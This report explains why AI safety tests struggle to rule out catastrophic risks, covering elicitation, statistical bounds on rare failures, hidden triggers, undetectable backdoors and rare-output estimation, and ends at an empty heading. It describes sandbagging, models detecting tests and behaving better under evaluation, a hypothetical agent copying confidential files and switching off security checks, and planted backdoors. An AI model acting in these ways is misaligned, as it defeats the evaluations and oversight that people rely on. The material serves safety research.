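# Why AI safety tests struggle to find and measure catastrophic risks

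## What safety tests are asked to show

AI safety tests check a model for abilities or habits that could contribute to serious harm. This report is about catastrophic risk, which is possible harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run the tests, and developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. The tests can show that a danger exists, but they seldom show that one is absent, and they rarely give a reliable estimate of how likely the harm is.

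A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or computer code. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. For example, an agent given a fault report might open the files, change the code, run it and try again. This behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well, rather than from rules written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, explains that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. An engineer can work out from drawings what load a bridge will bear, but there are no such drawings for a model, so most of what anyone knows about its abilities comes from running it and watching.

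### The methods and the decisions they inform

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred multiple-choice questions on virology scored by the share the model gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and allow comparison between models. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer xAI applies stronger safeguards based on scores on public benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.

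A capability test measures what a model can do when testers make it try. To learn whether an agent could attack computer networks, testers might give it a copy of a well-defended system and tools to probe it, then see whether it gets in. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety findings on that model, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had to strengthen its protections before release because of this finding. Some capability tests also measure people. An uplift trial measures how much better people with access to a model perform than people without it. Anthropic ran one on virology protocols for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

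Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. To test it, evaluators give the model ordinary work and look for misconduct. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and counted signs of serious misbehaviour. Astra drew roughly half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also withheld broad access to Astra from its own staff until the model had undergone tests of this general kind.

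In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, changing their approach as they go. They often look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI scores some of these attacks by the worst result. If the attacker gets 50 attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Developers use the results to find weaknesses, fix them before release and check that old attacks no longer work.

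An audit is a structured examination of a model or its developer, often by outsiders with more access than ordinary users have. It provides a second opinion on whether to release a model. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5 was still much worse than its human engineers at AI research, and reported that testing by METR, an independent evaluation group, was consistent with that conclusion.

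A safety case uses such evidence to argue in writing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that an agent could do serious damage only by acting unnoticed, that tests show it cannot evade monitoring, and that the monitoring covers everything it does, so it may be allowed to work on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" of roughly this form once its systems have the access and skill to commit sabotage with lasting consequences. The policy adds that early versions of the argument may rest largely on what the models are unable to do. Those versions would depend heavily on tests that found no dangerous ability.

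### From a score to a harm

Using a test result to judge the risk of a catastrophe requires three inferences. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. The first inference is from the score to an ability (the model understands laboratory work), the second is from that ability to behaviour in use (it will give a malicious user real help), and the third is from that behaviour to harm (the user will make and release something dangerous).

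Each inference can fail separately. Models can sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates the score. Bengio and colleagues list this among the reasons many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. To show how the inference from test scores to real use can fail, they cite a study of models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. For biological weapons, the last inference is also uncertain, because it is hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the physical work still holds people back.

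Even a sound test may not measure what the reader assumes it does. OpenAI builds some of its safety benchmarks from cases its earlier models handled badly. The company warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average traffic, so a 5% failure rate does not mean that 5% of real conversations go wrong. The benchmarks are useful for checking whether a new model improves on an old one.

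Risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates risk analysis, which estimates these two things, from the later decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Model tests provide only part of a risk analysis because they describe the model, and likelihood and severity also depend on who uses it, what other resources those people have, and what obstacles they face.

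### Why presence is easier to show than absence

If an agent breaks into the test system even once, that shows the model can do it with the tools it was given, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. The exception is when the test was faulty, for example because the password was in an open file or the answer was in the training data.

If the model does not break in, the result alone does not show why. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have allowed too few attempts or left out a tool that any real attacker would have. The model may also have refused because of its safety training, but would have complied if asked differently. Or it may have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

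These alternatives are plausible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers had not always let the model reason step by step before answering, or taken the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had missed much, and it may well be right, but it could not have known this from the failed tasks alone. Sandbagging is plausible too, because when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform on evaluations without being detected. This is not evidence that Astra does so without being told to, but it means the possibility cannot be dismissed by assuming that the model lacks the ability.

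The same asymmetry applies to propensities. A single act of sabotage in a realistic setting shows that a model will sometimes commit sabotage, while ten thousand uneventful tasks show only that it did not do so on those tasks. The worst thing testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model could do, but safety decisions usually need an upper bound.

### Four ways to miss a danger

An AI system can do well on safety tests and still be dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release Heron, an agent that does office and programming work. Heron has completed 10,000 simulated tasks without taking a harmful action. It has failed every exercise in a test of its ability to attack industrial control systems. A red team has tested it for two weeks and found no problems. Heron is nevertheless dangerous in four ways.

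About once in 50,000 tasks, Heron misreads an instruction and wipes a company's backups. This failure was simply too rare to turn up in the sample. With 10,000 tasks the chance of seeing no instance at all is about 82%, so the clean record was the likely outcome. Customers who give Heron a million tasks a day will see it some 20 times daily. (How tight a limit a clean record can place on a failure rate is a matter of calculation, and the answer is often discouraging.)

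Heron can also attack industrial control systems. It failed the exercises because the testers gave it one attempt at each and no software for analysing the controllers' code. A user who supplies that software and lets the agent run for a week gets a working attack. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers measured and what someone could later get the agent to do.

The simulated offices had tidy folders, staff with stock names and no old email. Heron detected these signs, and it behaves more carefully when a setting looks like a test. In real offices it copies confidential files to places it has no permission to use. A model's recognition that it may be under test is called "evaluation awareness". It directly threatens the inference from test to use, because Heron did behave carefully in the test, but that behaviour was not representative of what it does in real offices.

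Finally, customers run Heron for months. It keeps notes, exchanges messages with other companies' agents, and gradually comes to treat a shortcut in its notes as standing permission to switch off security checks. This behaviour arises only under conditions of use, and the tests could not have produced it because none lasted longer than a day or included another company's agent.

The distinctions matter because different kinds of failure need different remedies. Running another million simulated tasks would very probably expose the wiped backups. It would not expose the copied files, because Heron would still recognise the tidy simulated offices, or habits that take months to form. More effort and better tools would reveal the attack skill, but not a failure that doesn't depend on either. In practice the categories overlap somewhat. A trigger (an input or circumstance that switches on behaviour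 otherwise absent) may be very rare in the tests but routine in some part of real use, so a failure to detect it could fit either category.

### Can current tests rule out a harmful capability?

Two large international assessments published in 2026 concluded that tests cannot currently show that an AI system is safe. Bengio and colleagues write that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, and that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They add that when a red team finds no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources. They also contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance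 that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

The other assessment came from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. They agreed that today's tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that established methods cannot estimate a model's worst case with high confidence. They thought testers could narrow the gap by using a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, giving it tools, or making small changes to its internal numbers to see how it responds. These methods raise the lower bound on what the model can do, but they don't establish an upper bound.

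The two verdicts are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first assessment and sat on the steering committee of the second, which drew on the first. They are probably best read as one widely shared judgement about present methods, and neither proves that better tests are impossible.

### How developers use capability thresholds

Developers still have to decide, and most of the large ones use capability thresholds to do so. A threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, that triggers a promised response, such as adding a particular safeguard. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, and these if-then commitments are a key part of them. The frameworks draw the line at capability, near the beginning of the chain of inference, where tests are most informative. They typically set no explicit limit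 on the probability of harm, whereas aviation and nuclear power would.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and none as High for AI self-improvement.

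On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. By September 1 it had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with added safeguards. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that only a small group of trusted testers would have access to its most powerful cyber capabilities. Further testing could settle the question in this case because the model did meet the threshold.

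Anthropic did not get such an answer from its biology tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

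The current policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Testers can hardly have a team build the weapon to check this, so they rely on partial tests and expert judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 above the lower threshold and below the higher one, "with some uncertainty".

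When unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, both companies have acted as if it had. This is sensible, and it shifts some of the burden of proof onto those who claim the model is safe. But such doubt usually arises because a model's scores come close to the threshold. Heron's scores were not close to any threshold, so under either company's rules it would have been released with the ordinary protections.

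## How many clean tests it takes to bound a rare failure

Heron, the hypothetical agent, completed 10,000 simulated tasks without harm, although it wipes a company's backups about once in every 50,000 tasks. Its maker could not have determined the true rate from this clean record, but a short calculation would have shown how high the rate might still be.

Let p be the chance that any one task goes wrong, and n the number of tasks. Assume that the tasks are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect another. The chance that all n go well is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−pn), so pn is about ln 20, or 2.996, and the limit on p is about 3/n.

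This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. If none of 100 patients has died, the death rate could still be as high as 3%. This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. A tester who wants 99% confidence instead of 95% replaces the 3 with 4.6.

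Heron's 10,000 clean tasks put its failure rate below 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. That bound is correct, but it is 15 times the true rate. For a model that passes all of 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people use that model a billion times a day, its test record is consistent with up to three million failures a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent tests needed (95% confidence) | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses |
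|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also gives three billion as the number of runs needed for a one-in-a-billion claim. If each of Heron's tasks took ten minutes, that many runs would take about 57,000 years, or seven months with 100,000 copies running in parallel. The paper also describes a way to reduce the number of tests for ordinary programs. If analysis proves that a program is correct on all but a small fraction of its inputs, testers need to sample only the remainder. Nobody can yet provide that kind of proof about a harmful behaviour in a large AI model.

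Clean tests provide much stronger evidence about common failures than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how far a clean result should shift belief between two harm rates, one twice the other. A clean result on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, is about 14 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. If the two candidate rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one. At rates around one in 100,000, it provides almost no evidence for either. Benchmarks of the present size are therefore useful for assessing everyday harms, but Kaur finds them several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

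### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers met this difficulty long before modern AI. The target they quoted most often for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this target is less extreme than it looks, because it leaves about a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Those odds imply roughly 100 million hours of flying. A model used a billion times a day has ten times as many uses in one day as that fleet has flying hours in 30 years, so a failure rate that would be excellent for an aircraft could be poor for a popular AI system.

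Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to observe a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

They then looked for ways to avoid the wait, such as fixing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. They fitted such a trend to test data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired version. A developer that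 retrains a model to remove an unwanted behavior has much the same problem, because the earlier test results came from the old model.

Redundancy was the other way around this problem. If three separately written programs vote on every answer, each fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, a majority should fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence predicts. Testers can't establish independence by watching for joint failures, because the ones that matter are too rare to see. Multiplying the miss rate of an AI model's refusal training by the miss rate of a separate monitor also assumes that the two fail independently.

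Computing has become much cheaper since then, and AI models are easier to run in parallel than flight computers were. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the question after 20 years and judged that their basic message still held. They accepted that fast simulation had made very long test runs feasible, but thought the doubt had moved to whether the test set-up and the method of judging the answers were trustworthy. If the program that grades Heron's work cannot detect a certain kind of sabotage, three billion clean grades are no evidence that such sabotage is absent. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers attributing a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the budget and what engineers already know about similar systems.

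### What the tester believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test record, but most people who judge a system also have some view of it before the tests begin, which statisticians call a prior. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much the prior matters. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further s hours without failing is, by their analysis, t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a tester would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds of a billion more.

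A tester with a favourable prior can claim more, but most of the support for the claim comes from the prior. In one example, a program runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the tester wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To conclude this, the tester must have believed before the test that the chance was already about 46%.

Sometimes a strong prior is reasonable, and leaving it out would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, take the case of a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before an X-ray. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the risk below 1.8%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that experience lowers the limit to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues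 also show that when there are no failures, priors meant to express no opinion can produce very different limits. For the same 167 patients, these "neutral" priors give limits anywhere from 1.8% to almost zero.

It is hard to say what the equivalent of the old contrast agent should be for a new AI model. A developer might appeal to its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a method succeeds again as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if it has succeeded n times out of n and the judge began with no opinion. Ten safe models in a row would give 11/12, or about 92%, which is not very reassuring when a failure could be catastrophic. This calculation also assumes that the eleventh model is of the same kind as the first ten. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and a new AI model is often of interest precisely because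 it can do things that earlier ones could not.

Testing does little to settle disagreements about whether a model has a rare fault. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous fault that shows up once in 100,000 tasks, and another thinks the chance is 1%. After 1,000 clean tests, the first should lower their estimate to about 49.7% and the second to about 0.99%.

### Tests that repeat themselves, and tests that differ from use

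The reasoning so far assumes that tests are independent of each other and drawn from the situations the model will meet. AI tests usually don't fully meet either assumption.

Evaluators often ask a model the same question many times, reword it slightly, or ask several questions about one passage, so the answers are correlated. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts. Based on how similar the responses to each prompt were, they provided about as much information as 1,716 independent responses. If 8,830 safety tests with no failures were correlated to the same degree, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.17% instead of 0.03%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several standard ways of calculating a margin of error for results from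 clustered questions, and only one that explicitly modelled the clusters had the right error rate across sample sizes.

For rare failures, even the discounted figure may be too optimistic. If none of the 350 prompts mentions backups, running each one a thousand more times won't show what Heron does to backups. The number of different situations tested matters more than the number of responses, but there is no agreed way to count situations.

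Test inputs also have to resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini insisted on this for conventional software. They noted that the reliability of the same operating system varied greatly between sites, and that no method could convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. The problem is worse with AI models, which people use for almost anything they can put into words. Users change their habits after release, partly because of what the model can do, and some search for inputs that make it fail. An attacker who finds such an input can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill rather than on an average over ordinary requests.

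Ordinary software shares this last problem. An engineer can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry in use and infer that it will bear lighter loads. Software has no equivalent stress factor. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from particular combinations of circumstances, so surviving a hard test does not guarantee surviving an easier one. AI models seem to fail at least as irregularly.

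### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out mathematically how far wrong a black-box tester can go when tests and use differ. Such a tester sends inputs to a model and sees its outputs but not its internal workings.

The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one. The two behave identically unless the input contains a trigger, and on those inputs the unsafe model does harm. The quantities are:

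- ε (epsilon), the share of test inputs that contain the trigger;
- δ (delta), the share of inputs in real use that contain it, which is larger;
- L, the loss gap, or how much worse the average outcome is when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- m, the number of tests.

The tester wants to estimate the average loss in real use. For the unsafe model this is at least δL higher than for the safe one. The chance that m tests contain no trigger at all is (1 − ε)^m, and when that happens both models produce the same record, which gives the tester no grounds for choosing between them. Suppose that the two models were equally likely to begin with. Whatever estimate the tester then makes will be on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values half the time, and an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least half the gap. Half of a half is a quarter. So for at least one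 of the models the tester's average error is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that always fails in snow and never otherwise. Suppose snow falls on one test drive in 10,000, but half of a customer's trips are in snow. Then ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.5 and L is 1. The chance of seeing no snow in 1,000 test drives is about 90%, and the bound on the average error is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. That is a large error, since the customer's true failure rate is 0.5 with this car and would be 0 with one that handles snow. Applied to the same 1,000 drives without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is reasonable for the test roads but more than 160 times too low for the customer, whose car fails on 50% of trips.

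Srivastava also gives the number of tests, m, needed for the trigger to appear at least once. If the tester accepts a chance η (eta) of missing it, m must be at least ln(1/η)/ε. Accepting a 5% chance means about 30,000 test drives, and accepting 1% means about 46,000. The 5% figure is the rule of three again, since ln 20 is about 3. When the trigger never appears in the tests, ε is zero and no number of tests is enough. Heron's copying of confidential files is an example, because its trigger is the absence of any sign of a test.

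The theorem concerns the worst case. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and the calculation does not estimate the probability that any particular model has one. It also assumes that the unsafe model's behavior on other inputs shows no sign of the problem. In practice, a car that cannot cope with snow may also be unsteady in heavy rain, which would lead an alert tester to suspect a problem with snow.

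### Testers who go looking

A tester who thinks of snow can also take the car to the mountains. Srivastava has a separate theorem for adaptive testers, who choose each input based on earlier answers, and its bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), is much weaker. With the same numbers, the minimum error is about 0.00002, about 5,000 times smaller than before. The proof relies on scattering the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that no strategy finds them faster than guessing. But users then encounter them as rarely as testers do, on average, so the large gap between ε and δ disappears.

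Srivastava restores the gap with a cryptographic assumption that only someone holding a secret key can reverse certain functions in a practical amount of time. The model acts harmfully only when one part of the input is the solution to a puzzle set by the other part. Whoever holds the key can put a solved puzzle into every input in real use, making δ equal to 1, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of hitting on one. The tester must also be unable to run the function forwards, because otherwise they could start from a solution and make up a matching puzzle. Cryptographers widely make assumptions of this kind but have not proved them. The theorem describes a danger that someone sets up on purpose and keeps triggering with solved puzzles. An accidental danger that is common in use, such as snow, doesn't depend on a secret key, so a tester with enough imagination to look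 for it can still find it.

Kaur considers a red-team method that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the harm rate in question is one in 1,000, one failure by this method would be as much evidence of a model's safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% as an illustration and did not measure them. Measuring them would require models already known to be dangerous or acceptable in the relevant way, and few such models exist for catastrophic behaviour. A method that succeeds against nearly every model is no use here, because its rare failures do not separate safe models from unsafe ones.

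### Planted behaviour and access to a model's internals

Cryptography sets a firmer limit when the person who trained the model is the adversary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm hides a backdoor in the program that lets anyone with a secret key change a decision by altering an application very slightly. The bank can check the program's accuracy on ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

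Their first result applies to any model. It uses digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. With them, a malicious trainer can alter a model so that no efficient tester limited to queries will find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. This holds even if the tester chooses every query, which Srivastava's passive tester cannot do, as long as nobody can forge the signatures.

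Inspecting the program itself would often help the bank, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it is not always enough. For certain simple training methods, they show how to plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect, even with access to every internal number and all the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. This result rests on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The proof covers random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, not today's large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

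A common way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to secretly add training examples that pair the trigger with the bad response. A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), proves that an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples cannot hide the triggering condition in this strong sense. If training on those examples taught the model the condition, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models of moderate size with two conditions that depended on a secret key. Both attacker and defender succeeded when the condition was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their trainer controls the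 randomness or the internal numbers directly. It therefore matters who trained a model and whether anyone can verify how they did it.

Kaneko's defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs already marked as triggering or harmless. That is a demanding requirement before anyone has seen the behaviour, and Srivastava's theorem on internal access has a similar one. In the theorem, the tester uses a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags inputs on which the hidden condition seems to be active. If the probe catches 90% of the true cases, wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and flags 47.5% of all inputs, the tester can correct for both kinds of error and work out that the condition is active on 50%. A probe can detect the condition without any visible harm, which is an advantage over watching outputs. But the inputs must come from actual use,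 the tester must know the probe's error rates, and making the risk estimate ten times as precise takes about a hundred times as many samples. Before release, a developer has no actual use to sample from, and measuring the probe's error rates takes known examples of the condition it is meant to find.

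## Experiments that estimate rare harmful outputs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but a test record usually counts each question as one pass or one failure. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and instructions on another. If a model answers some request harmfully once in 1,000 times, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, while a user who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

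### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models that anyone can download 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests contained no jailbreaks. For each request, the researchers collected one answer in which the model always chose the most likely token, and 10,000 in which it picked tokens by the usual random sampling. Another model scored how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions.

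| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more requests.

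The right-hand column counts requests, so a request is included even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were harmless. The threshold for harm was also fairly low. One answer counted as harmful offered the "general steps" for making a fake passport, with a warning that this is illegal.

This kind of count is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs much less often than that on plain refusals, though it may err more often on other models' less clear-cut answers.

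### Sampling from a less safe copy

Brute-force sampling used more than three million answers per model but still could not measure probabilities much below one in 10,000. Importance sampling is an old statistical method for making estimates with fewer samples. The tester draws answers from a second model that misbehaves often, then corrects for how much more likely that model is than the original to write each answer.

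Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the second model does. Anyone with access to both models can compute these by multiplying the probabilities each model gives the answer's tokens. Each harmful answer counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and each harmless one counts as 0. The estimate is the average over all the samples.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the second model gives harmful answers half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as it is from the original. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 250 will be harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

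Angell and colleagues made the second model by comparing the original's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave them a direction associated with refusing, which they partly removed while the model was writing. Removing more of it makes the second model give more harmful answers, but also makes it less like the original, and the weights become erratic. They therefore blended the two models' token probabilities, or had the second model write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it. Their estimates generally agreed with the brute-force counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

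This work grew out of a more abstract problem that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which was how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by sampling. They fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers (modern models have dozens) and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000. Importance sampling, which here meant choosing inputs likely to produce the token, did best. Angell and colleagues instead keep the input fixed and vary the answer.

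Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolation. They recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimated how often it would reach the levels that produce the rare token. This was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because all hashes are about equally likely.

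Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that produce the harmful output, as red teaming does, and then uses them to estimate the output's probability. If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this often happened for the rarest outputs. They also found that the best method depends on which errors are worse. Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probability, so it was the better choice when missing a real danger was much worse than a false alarm.

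### Checking the estimates

Importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are written as fiction and half are offered as general background. If the unsafe copy almost never writes fiction, most sets of samples will contain only background answers. Estimates from those sets will be half the true value, yet the weights will look steady. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that testers cannot use the weights they observe to confirm that they have sampled every kind of harmful answer.

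Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method of Angell and colleagues on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples, the method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which did better, and they ran each test only five times. Errors of this size hardly matter when judging whether a risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

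Their other, more worrying finding came from an experiment in which a small model wrote stories. They estimated how often the stories would be toxic, then broadened the definition of "toxic" and reused the same samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, and the estimate was too low. The unsafe copy had been tuned to produce the original kind of toxic story, so it gave too little weight to the newly included ones. If a tester defines the harm too narrowly at the start, rescoring the samples can't reliably correct the estimate.

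Yang and colleagues have measured much rarer events, down to one in a billion. They adjust a copy of the model in small steps so that it produces the event more often, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. For the rarest events in their main test, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for the adjustment. Individual estimates were still rough, as 95% of those made with 128 samples typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

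They could check this only because of the events they chose. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% by plain sampling takes around 100 billion runs. In the main test, the event was a chosen token appearing in a short text, and a model's own token probabilities show how likely that is. Events like sabotage have no such shortcut, so it would be hard to show that a method works for them even if it does.

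### Small changes in wording

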